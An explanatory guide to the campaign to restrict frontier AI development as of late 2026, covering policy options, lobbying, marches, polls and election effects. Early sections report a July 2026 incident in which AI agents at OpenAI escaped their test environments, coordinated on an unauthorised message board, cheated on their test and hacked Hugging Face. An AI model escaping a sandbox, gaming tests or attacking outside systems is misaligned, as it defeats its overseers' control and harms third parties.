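# What citizens, lawmakers, donors, scientists and lab employees can do to restrict AI development

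## What the campaign asks for and what each group controls

The campaign to restrict AI development brings together organisations, politicians, researchers and some employees of AI companies who want governments to slow, license or prohibit work on the most powerful AI systems. Its organisations include ControlAI, which lobbies legislators, and PauseAI, a volunteer network that also holds protests. The campaign's members do not all want the same law, but they share a fear that companies will build systems that people can no longer control, and many think human extinction is a possible result. By December 2026, bills to ban the most extreme kind of system were before the US Congress and the UK Parliament, but neither government supported a ban.

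Campaigners often cite an incident from July 2026. During a test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a several-day attack that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board to help one another cheat on the test and that 700 of them joined the attack.

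### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Because that group changes as better systems appear, a law needs some other criterion so that developers can tell whether it covers them. One candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rough estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. This measure appeals to regulators because developers can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But engineers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number of operations, so any threshold becomes outdated.

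Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that exceeds human ability across most domains, though bills define it differently. The US bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Sanders describes ASI as a mind smarter than any human and able to operate "independently beyond our control" (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). A system that beat people at every mental task but acted only on request would meet the bill's definition but arguably not Sanders's description.

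A change in US government terminology has since made the word "superintelligence" harder to use. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order directing the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A federal document about "Super Intelligence" may therefore concern ordinary software, while campaigners still use the word in its narrow sense.

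### From disclosure rules to a treaty

Disclosure rules are the least demanding for developers. They require a company to tell the government or the public what dangers it has found and to report accidents, but they don't limit what it may train.

Emergency shutdown powers would let a minister or an agency order a company to stop a training run or switch off a system. They work only if an official learns of the problem in time and decides to use them. According to Greenblatt, the OpenAI agents in July worked out a universal cheat for their test within four hours.

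Licensing shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which needs official approval before it trains or releases anything, whereas under a shutdown power an official must find a reason to intervene. It matters a good deal whether approval is required before training or only before release. A licence for release alone would let a company run a model in-house for months, and the July attack began in a company's own test.

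A pause is a temporary halt to development that ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. A pause with a set date can end before anything is solved, while one with a condition can last so long that it becomes a ban in practice. The Sanders–Casar bill uses a condition. It would stop development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had put safety rules in place. After that, developers would need federal approval before deployment.

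A ban is a lasting legal prohibition on building or running a kind of AI system. It lasts longer than a pause but can be much narrower. A ban on superintelligence could leave every existing product on the market, while a pause would also stop work on the next ordinary frontier model. ControlAI's *How to Help* recommends laws that cover both superintelligence and its precursors, meaning the abilities, resources or research aims that could lead to it. The reasoning is that a law that applied only once a superintelligence existed would come too late to enforce.

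An international treaty would extend any of these limits to other countries. It is the usual reply to the objection that a country that restrains itself lets its rivals take the lead. It is also the hardest demand to meet, because each party needs a way to verify that the others are keeping to the agreed limit. Sanders wants his bill to direct the US government to work with other countries towards a worldwide prohibition. By late 2026, there was only a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents.

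### What each group controls

Citizens control their votes and attention. ControlAI's plan is to design policies and then persuade policymakers to adopt them, and ordinary supporters help with the second step. It mainly asks individual Americans to contact their senators through an automated form. PauseAI's *Take action* lists more options, from flyers to protests. It calls emails to politicians "completely overpowered" but gives no figures to support this.

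Only lawmakers can make a rule binding on a company that opposes it. They can also hold hearings and summon executives to testify, which takes far fewer votes than passing a law. In the United States, a bill needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. With a president who rejects a slowdown, any strong bill would need two-thirds.

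Donors can use their money to pay lawyers to draft bills, organisers to bring people to meetings, and researchers who would otherwise work for companies, but they cannot compel anyone to act.

Scientists supply evidence and technical design. Most legislators cannot judge whether a model is dangerous or whether a threshold makes sense, so they rely on people who can. Engineers also determine whether a limit can be checked. PauseAI also asks people who work in AI not to develop or spread ideas that would make systems much faster.

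Lab employees control their inside knowledge and their labour. The METR investigators needed OpenAI's permission to enter the building and took six days to reach a partial understanding, whereas staff see such things as they happen. Basu writes that on the day of Trump's order, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those warnings must have come from people inside the company. Employees' choice of where to work may also influence safety practices. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in telling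 this story, but it suggests that employers pay attention to what scarce workers want.

No group can achieve much alone. For example, a rule might require a developer to wait 60 days before using a new model to work on the next one. A legislator has to introduce the rule, and colleagues will give it time only if constituents have shown that they care. Donors pay the people who draft the text and organise those constituents. Scientists have to define what counts as "working on the next model" and devise a way to check for it using logs or chips. If a company starts on day 20, its own engineers will be the first to know.

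### Where things stood in December 2026

A company has proposed something close to that 60-day wait. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, called recursive self-improvement, and this had made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer. The other was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned swarm, meaning one whose aims departed as far from its developers' intentions, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offered no calculation for this forecast.

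His plan had three parts: outside evaluators with employee-like access at each company, common standards and limits on the pace of development among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk responded favourably.

Amodei, whom some campaigners quote as an ally, wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. These demands go further than disclosure but stop short of a pause. Parekh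 (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, noted that Anthropic adopted a speed limit of its own, but set it at 14 days rather than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law, and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

The White House does not want any of this written into law for now. Two days after the chief executives' appeals in September, Trump answered that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). At the end of the month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, mentions future laws only vaguely, and leaves enforcement to the signatories.

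In Britain, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would prohibit superintelligence. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). On 30 November Burnham took a sharper tone, warning of a "dangerous tipping point" and promising to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He proposed four guardrails, which do not include a ban: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

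### The case for restriction and the case against

The argument for restriction starts from the fact that companies now use current AI models to develop the next ones, which speeds up the work. If the models' abilities grow faster than anyone's means of overseeing them, a company will eventually run a system it cannot correct, and a mistake with such a system might be permanent. Since the developers are in a race, none of them can be relied on to stop in time, so the law should stop them all.

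The early steps of the argument have official support. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, wrote to Burnham on 29 November that on the current course capabilities could outrun the ability to control them. Burnham read that passage to a committee of MPs (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute also told him that no known method guarantees that a model will consistently do what its developers intend (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). But it called itself "highly uncertain" about the overall course, and the harm it foresaw in the passage Burnham read was "potentially significant", which is far short of extinction. The last steps of the argument rest on reasoning about systems that do not yet exist. One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the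 July attack a major warning shot and possibly the last, but a sceptic can see it as an embarrassment that was contained.

This doubt comes from opposite political directions. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Trump called the dire warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) says he and his allies dismiss the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving. Other critics regard talk of doom as advertising for the industry and would rather society dealt with the harms AI does at human scale. The charge of self-interest has some force against a chief executive but less against a government institute with nothing to sell. Amodei objects instead to treating the risk from AI as fixed. He argues that it depends on how carefully people build the systems, and he thinks careful choices can make it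 very small.

Restricting AI could also delay its benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and says his own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is even roughly right, each year of delay would lead to a great many preventable deaths. Amodei sells the technology, but Burnham also expects large gains in health research within a decade. How much a restriction would delay cures depends on whether they require superintelligence or only better versions of existing AI, which nobody has settled. If better versions are enough, a narrow ban on superintelligence would sacrifice little of the benefit, while a general pause would sacrifice a lot.

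How much a delay helps also depends on what people do with it. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones available then. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety research. Supporters of a ban are not confident that a fixed period would be enough.

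The remaining objection is that an agency that can refuse a training run has the power to decide who may build the most valuable technology of the period, and for what purpose. It could favour established companies, which can afford the paperwork, or serve a government that wants the technology for itself. Some researchers who have drafted a treaty against superintelligence admit that it could enable authoritarian abuse, but they accept this because they think the present race makes such abuse, and the other dangers, more likely. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that a handful of unconstrained companies already set the pace, and he sees the one whose chief executive proposes to slow down as winning.

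## Citizens: writing to representatives, meeting them and marching

Citizens can help vote their own legislator out, which gives them an advantage over campaign groups such as ControlAI, even though ControlAI's staff can explain superintelligence better than most voters can. But legislators can only grant requests within their power, and many letters about AI contain no such request. For example, a letter might ask a backbench MP (one who is not a minister) to stop the AI race, which the MP has no means of doing.

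### Choosing a request

Constituents can ask their member of the US Congress to co-sponsor a bill, identified by its number. Congress publishes the list of co-sponsors, so anyone can check whether the member did so. Members who decline may still agree to make a public statement or question a witness at a hearing.

PauseAI US, which runs separately from the other PauseAI groups, trained volunteers in Washington in 2026 to ask lawmakers first to support a global treaty halting frontier AI development and to make a public statement on extinction risk. The moderate fallback was to ask for support for a bipartisan bill on evaluating advanced AI. Volunteers meeting members of the foreign affairs committees could also ask for a hearing on a possible treaty, which only those members could grant.

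Asking an MP to co-sponsor a bill is of little use in Westminster, because a bill carries the names of at most twelve MPs and the sponsor usually picks them before presenting it. An MP can instead sign a statement, attend a debate, or table a written question, which a minister answers in public. Ministers cannot openly back a bill that the government opposes and keep their jobs. A constituent whose MP is a minister can more realistically ask them to forward the letter to the responsible department and send back the reply.

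One request per contact is enough. An office that receives five will answer the easiest.

### What staff do with each kind of contact

Staff read almost everything constituents send before the member does, and the member usually doesn't read it at all. In a congressional office, an intern or junior aide checks that the sender lives in the district, then logs the message by subject and position. Staff log identical form emails as a batch and send the same standard reply to each. The member may see the total in a weekly summary. A letter in the sender's own words takes longer to deal with, and a good one may reach the aide who handles technology. Whoever answers a phone call notes the caller's name, postcode and position. A meeting with an aide lasts perhaps half an hour, and the aide often writes the member a note afterwards. British MPs have fewer staff and see many constituents themselves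 at surgeries, which are regular appointments in the constituency.

For *Communicating with Congress* (2011), the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that trains congressional offices, asked staff what would influence an undecided member. Nearly all named a visit from a constituent, and close to nine in ten named an individual letter or email. Far fewer named form messages. These are staff members' opinions about their own employers, and nobody checked them against votes.

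The quickest option is a ready-made tool such as the one in ControlAI's *How You Can Help*, which produces an email, letter or call in one to three minutes. *How You Can Help* says each contact "makes a massive difference", but UK figures suggest a smaller effect. Supporters there had sent over 10,000 emails by May 2026, which brought in an estimated 5 to 10 parliamentary signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*.

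Personal-looking emails may also be losing their value. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 US state legislators, some written by people and some by GPT-3, an early language model. They report in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023) that legislators answered both kinds at almost the same rate. Anyone can now produce a thousand different personal-looking letters in an afternoon, so offices have good reason to give more weight to phone calls and in-person meetings.

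### Preparing for a meeting and following up

To get a meeting, a constituent emails the office with a home address, the subject and the request, then phones a few days later if nobody replies. A group of two to four people works well. At least one must live in the district, and it helps if one person can answer technical questions and another knows the bill. Some PauseAI volunteers in Washington split the work this way.

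The group should agree beforehand who will make the request and bring the request on a single sheet of paper. It should also expect to hear that a slowdown would let China win. PauseAI's volunteers respond by pointing to the treaty and to similar agreements that rivals reached during the Cold War. If the group doesn't know an answer, it is better to say so and send it later, because an aide who repeats a false claim to the member will not see that group again.

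In the meeting, the visitors say where they live and why they care, make their request early, and then stop talking. Aides are polite to everybody, so "the senator shares your concerns" doesn't mean the senator has agreed to the request. The useful next question is what the senator would need to see before deciding.

Someone should write down the date, the aide's name, the request and the exact answer the same day. A thank-you email with the sheet attached gives the office a written record, and setting a date for the next contact helps keep the request from being forgotten. One PauseAI organiser wrote politely to his representative's office for weeks until he persuaded it. When several groups keep such records, they can tell which members are undecided and stop spending time on the rest.

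The law places few limits on contacting a representative. Neither the United States nor Britain requires an unpaid constituent to register as a lobbyist to do so. But offering a donation in return for a vote can be bribery, and repeated abusive or threatening contact can be criminal harassment.

### What ControlAI has done

ControlAI lobbies lawmakers professionally, as a constituent might lobby one office, but across a whole legislature. lgonza describes a five-step funnel in which staff write to lawmakers without an introduction, brief those who agree to meet, and ask each to sign a statement, then speak publicly, then act in parliament. ControlAI wants to reach every relevant person and get a public position from each. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, explains that countries will take on the burden of preventing superintelligence only if their decision-makers understand the danger,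 and that many lawmakers had never heard of this danger before the meeting.

It is easy to run the campaign's numbers together, so the table separates what ControlAI and its supporters did from what lawmakers did afterwards.

| | Figure | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Activity** | | | |
| Lawmakers briefed | 279, plus over 90 US congressional offices | March 2026 | Andrea |
| Lawmakers briefed in the US, UK, Canada and Germany | over 400 | undated | ControlAI |
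| Messages to US and UK lawmakers | over 160,000, from over 30,000 people | January 2026 | Andrea |
| Messages to US elected officials | over 195,000 | undated | ControlAI |
| **Response** | | | |
| UK signatories of the statement | 125 | 5 May 2026 | lgonza |
| Canadian supporters | over 30 | undated | ControlAI |
| House of Lords debates | 2 | May 2026 | lgonza |
| MPs and peers asking for a ban bill | over 70 | 11 September 2026 | Stan |

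Of the 125 UK signatories, 93 sat at Westminster and the others in the devolved legislatures. The 93 were split almost evenly between the two houses, so about 7 per cent of the 650 MPs signed. The signatories agreed that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security and that Britain should regulate the most powerful AI by law. Regulation falls short of a ban, so signing the statement cannot count as support for one. The September letter did ask for a ban, and Stan reports that its signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

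Parliamentary action has followed in two countries. In March 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors tabled an amendment that would let the government order data centres to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI advised on the amendment. Canadian parliamentary committees held hearings on superintelligence after one ControlAI employee spent months briefing members. None of this had produced a legal limit on AI development by December 2026.

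It is unclear how much of the response the briefings caused. lgonza acknowledges a conflict of interest as a member of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI. The analysis gives a conversion rate of 48.5 per cent among politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met its staff. If that rate applied to all of the 160 or so meetings, they would account for about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so would have come by email or from people who had made up their minds before the meeting. There was also no comparison group, and a peer who accepts a stranger's invitation to discuss extinction is probably more open to the subject than one who ignores it. Still, it is hard to believe that 125 politicians would have signed such a statement in sixteen months if nobody had asked them.

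Nearly all of these politicians were backbenchers or peers, who don't run departments. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings on AI between UK ministers and industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. The comparison is uneven because ControlAI focuses on Parliament and companies focus on ministers, but ministers decide whether a bill gets government time.

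An older British campaign shows how much support letters may need to produce a law. Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask in 2005 to demand a climate act. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion, and the Climate Change Act passed in 2008. By then most MPs accepted that the climate was changing, Friends of the Earth had well over a hundred staff, and a coalition of more than a hundred organisations supported it.

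PauseAI leaves more of the lobbying to volunteers. For its 2026 conference in Washington, PauseAI US arranged meetings with congressional staff for at least 60 people. The volunteers were encouraged by the meetings, but there is no public count of how many members of Congress changed position afterward.

In Britain, PauseAI published an open letter in August 2025 accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, and more than 60 politicians signed it. Google had not given the government's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI's organisers claim some credit, and they may deserve it, though Google could have had other reasons.

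### Experiments on contact with legislators

ControlAI's record can't show whether contact changes votes, because members who hear from many constituents differ in other ways from members who hear from few. Political scientists have avoided this problem by randomly choosing which legislators constituents would contact.

Daniel Bergan ran the first well-known test with two New Hampshire public interest groups that wanted the state to ban smoking in workplaces. Group members emailed a random selection of legislators but not the others. In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), he found that the emails had a substantial effect on how legislators voted.

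Bergan and Richard Cole tested the same idea with phone calls in Michigan. Constituents called randomly chosen legislators and asked them to vote for a bill against bullying in schools. *Call Your Legislator* (2015) reports that the calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) tested whether information alone, without pressure, changes votes. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled more than 10,000 New Mexicans about the governor's plan to spend a budget surplus, then sent half of the 70 members of the state House the results for their own districts. Those members voted much more in line with local opinion than the members who received no results. This should interest both supporters and opponents of a proposal, because a legislator who learns that the district dislikes it may vote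 against it.

If the Michigan effect carried over to AI, a campaign that got constituents to call 20 undecided lawmakers could expect 20 × 0.12 = 2.4 extra votes. That might decide a close committee vote, but it would rarely decide one in a chamber of several hundred. The 2.4 is an average, so any one campaign might gain no votes or five.

The 12-point figure is uncertain because Michigan has only 148 legislators. If opinion were evenly divided and researchers randomly split the legislators into two equal groups and treated both the same, the groups would still typically differ by about 8 points. Adjusting for party and past votes reduces this chance difference but does not eliminate it. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, in *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), report null effects from four field experiments in two state legislatures.

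Contact about AI will probably have less effect, for several reasons. A New Hampshire state representative serves about 3,300 people, so ten emails stand out, while a member of the US House serves about 760,000. If all 195,000 messages that ControlAI counts in the United States had gone to Congress, each member would have received about 360 over the whole campaign. A congressional office can easily get more than that in a week on all subjects.

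State legislators also had weak views or none on workplace smoking or school bullying, and no president was telling them how to vote. Legislators who restrict frontier AI oppose some of the richest companies in the world and, in the United States, the White House. In each of these three experiments a vote was coming up, whereas persuaded legislators can't vote on a bill that never leaves committee.

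Citizens who contact lawmakers about AI have an advantage because many lawmakers haven't yet taken a position. The experiments suggest that ordinary people can move these lawmakers, probably by less than 12 points each. The advantage will shrink as the parties take sides.

### Organising a march

A march can reach people who would never read a constituent's letter, but it needs more preparation. In England and Wales, organisers of a protest march must normally give the police written notice at least six clear days ahead, including the date, starting time, route and an organiser's name and address. Failing to do so is an offence. A rally that stays in one place needs no notice, but the police can impose conditions on both marches and rallies. In the United States, the rules vary by city. Organisers usually need a permit to close a street, use loudspeakers or hold a large gathering in a park.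 Officials may regulate the time and place, but they may not refuse a permit because they dislike the message. Blocking the entrance to a company's building can lead to arrest in any of these countries.

March organisers also have to recruit stewards, talk to the police, arrange first aid and make sure that the speakers all ask for the same thing. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the form for a London march in December 2026, collects people's postcodes, their choice of bloc (such as climate, trade union or student) and offers of help with outreach, film or fundraising. After the march, organisers can use the postcodes to sort marchers by constituency and send them to their MPs. PauseAI UK has found that people sign up more readily for a talk or conference than for a protest, so it plans the two close together and invites the audience of one to the other.

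### How many people have marched

PauseAI's first protest in Britain, in 2023, drew two people to Google DeepMind's office, according to Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026). On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and other groups marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta and demanded that the companies' chief executives publicly support a pause. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest yet about AI alone. The organisers counted more than 300 people, while a participant's account for Extinction Rebellion UK, *March Against the Machines* (2026), put the crowd in the thousands. The organisers' figure is safer because they had an incentive to overstate the turnout and still gave the lower number.

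A larger march followed on 21 November, from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. About 1,000 people took part, according to Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, though the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported only hundreds in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. On 5 December, Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug brought hundreds more along the same route and added demands about data centres.

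In San Francisco, hundreds of people walked past the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July (Hunter 2026, *Photos*). Later protests there were much smaller. About two dozen people rallied outside Dreamforce on 17 September (Torrez 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). On 20 October activists rallied in 50 US cities and campuses for a freeze on AI, but only about two dozen gathered outside OpenAI (KQED 2026, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*). Both small rallies were on working days, while all the big marches in either city were on Saturdays.

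Joining a campaign is much easier than going on a march. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI UK's campaign within days in September 2026, when there was heavy news coverage of AI agents hacking companies. Even if only 20,000 people joined, and everyone who marched in November was one of them, at most one in twenty of those who joined went on the march.

PauseAI UK's organisers estimate that attendance doubles about every seven months, and they hope for a march of a million people. Reaching that from 1,000 people would take ten doublings, or almost six years, but ControlAI thinks superintelligence could arrive before 2030. The organisers answer that a serious accident would bring people out far sooner.

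### Which protests persuade legislators

In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian politicians television news items about a demonstration, varying how respectable, united, numerous and committed the protesters appeared. They found that numbers and unity did most to change the politicians' views. Politicians who saw a large or united protest gave the issue more weight, moved towards the protesters' position and were more willing to act. The researchers measured intentions immediately after the clip, so the effect on votes is unknown.

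Both findings apply to the AI marches, but they are hard to act on together, because the quickest way to a larger crowd is to invite people with other complaints about AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* quotes Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, telling the February marchers, "We do not agree on everything." Their concerns ranged from safety to labour and art, and he argued that this variety was all the more reason to listen. Irreplaceable, which organised the October walkout, had partners as different as National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement, and some protesters in San Francisco carried signs about data centres' use of water. ControlAI, by contrast, refuses to support data-centre moratoriums because they don't deal with extinction risk. Wouters and Walgrave's results suggest that a mixed crowd will persuade best when everyone in it makes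 the same demand, even if their reasons differ.

The best evidence that protests change votes comes from the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people away in some places. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Madestam and colleagues used this as a natural experiment, since rain on a single day has nothing to do with local politics. They found that places where it stayed dry later had a stronger local movement and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections. Each additional protester led to well over one additional Republican vote. Members of Congress from places with large rallies also voted more conservatively.

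The AI campaign can't simply copy the Tea Party, which worked inside one party and could threaten its incumbents with primary challengers. PauseAI and ControlAI stay out of party politics. But the campaign can still learn from the Tea Party's rallies, which mattered because people went home and kept organising.

No similar study exists for AI protests. Burnham warned of a tipping point nine days after the November march, but he had also received the AI Security Institute's letter the day before, and alarming news about AI had been accumulating since July.

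### Hunger strikes and radical wings

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet followed outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive to promise that the company would stop releasing frontier models if its competitors did too. He stopped after about a week for health reasons, and Reichstadter lasted about a month. The strikes drew press coverage, but neither company met the strikers' demands. A long fast can permanently damage the body, and a company loses little by letting it continue.

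Experiments have given mixed results on whether disruptive protest helps or hurts the people who write polite letters, largely because they measure support for different groups. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found that extreme tactics such as blocking roads and damaging property reduced support for the movements that used them. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments in which some 2,800 people were given a description of a movement. A faction with radical tactics made the moderate faction look more reasonable by contrast and increased support for the moderates. Radical demands without radical tactics had no such effect.

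Field evidence from Britain fits this. Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway in 2022. They report in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024) that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became slightly more favourable to Friends of the Earth.

For AI, that might mean more goodwill towards ControlAI and less towards groups that blockade offices. But the people rating the organisations were members of the public, and a legislator also has to consider how an opponent would describe a meeting with the campaign. The contrast also only creates goodwill if people can tell the two groups apart, and most voters would struggle to say how PauseAI differs from Stop AI, a smaller group that has blockaded OpenAI's offices.

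### Threats and violence

The radicals in Simpson and colleagues' online questionnaire included fictional activists who used violence, but the questionnaire could not measure the effects of a real attack. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near non-violent protests moved towards the Democrats, the party then more associated with civil rights, by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. Violence by protesters turned news coverage towards crime and public order. He estimates that in 1968 this violence shifted white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 per cent and probably decided the presidential election.

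In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an apparent threat from a man who had been involved with the group Stop AI. Stop AI disowned him and restated its commitment to non-violence, but news reports still named the group.

Threats endanger the people they target and close off in-person meetings, the method that seems to work best for ordinary citizens. Two British MPs, Jo Cox in 2016 and David Amess in 2021, were murdered at or on the way to their constituency surgeries, where MPs meet the people they represent, and many MPs have since increased their security around the public. Staff who feel unsafe stop offering meetings, and they pass angry letters to the police instead of to the aide who covers technology.

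PauseAI US tells its volunteers to be non-violent and to follow the law strictly. Such a rule works only if organisers enforce it in online chat groups as well as on the street. They have to remove people who hint at violence, report credible threats to the police immediately and keep protests away from private homes.

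## Citizens: votes, candidate pledges and election money

Legislators pay attention to letters and marches partly because the people behind them can vote. But an issue influences elections only if candidates take different positions on it and some voters choose between them on that basis. Politicians must also believe that the issue affected the result, because a legislator who blames a colleague's defeat on petrol prices has no reason to change position on AI. In the United States in 2026, opposition to data centres (the buildings full of computers that AI runs on) met all these conditions in some places, but candidates rarely took different positions on superintelligence.

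### How many voters it takes

Suppose 60,000 people vote in a primary, the election in which a party chooses its candidate, and the winner leads by 4 points, or 2,400 votes. Each voter who switches from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two votes, so 1,201 switches reverse the result. In a general election with 300,000 votes and a margin of 2 points, or 6,000 votes, it takes 3,001 switches. Voters who would otherwise have stayed at home narrow the gap by only one vote each, so a campaign that relies on them needs 2,401 in the primary and 6,001 in the general election.

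Party loyalty makes voters much harder to move in a general election than in a primary, even though a smaller share of them could reverse the result in this example (1 per cent, against 2 per cent in the primary). Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments for *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) and estimated that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose. They did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow a party label.

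An idea that 70 per cent of people like can therefore have no effect on an election. Its effect depends on the few voters who would give up a candidate they otherwise prefer because they support the idea, minus those who would do so because they oppose it.

### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans and Britons want stricter rules for AI. Pew Research Center and Gallup, which don't campaign on AI regulation, published two of the polls in the table, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025). Campaigners paid for the other two. The Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited, published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). ControlAI commissioned the British poll, which Perrigo (2025) reported in *British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than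 Its Government Does*.

| Pollster and sponsor | Sample | What people had to choose or judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, with the Special Competitive Studies Project | 3,128 US adults, April–May 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Pew | 5,410 US adults, August 2024 | Whether the government will go too far in regulating AI or not far enough | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
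| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |
| YouGov, for ControlAI | 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | A law making developers prove their systems safe before release | 87% in favour |
| YouGov, for ControlAI | The same people | A law against developing smarter-than-human AI | 60% in favour |

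The ControlAI poll shows how much wording matters. Support dropped by 27 points when the question changed from proof of safety to prohibition, although the same people answered both. The Future of Life Institute's 64 per cent combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it was shown to be safe, so it can't count as support for a permanent ban. Gallup's question combines AI safety with data security, which people can want without having heard of superintelligence. However, the question does mention a trade-off, and its sponsor, a think tank that wants America to stay ahead of China in technology, had no obvious interest in this result. Support for a ban would probably be lower if the question mentioned China or delayed cures.

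Newer polls show that people are uneasy about AI, but not which laws they want. In an NBC News poll from March 2026, 57 per cent of voters thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). In a CNN poll in September, more than 75 per cent of people said they had fears or concerns about the growth of AI (Rouhandeh 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*).

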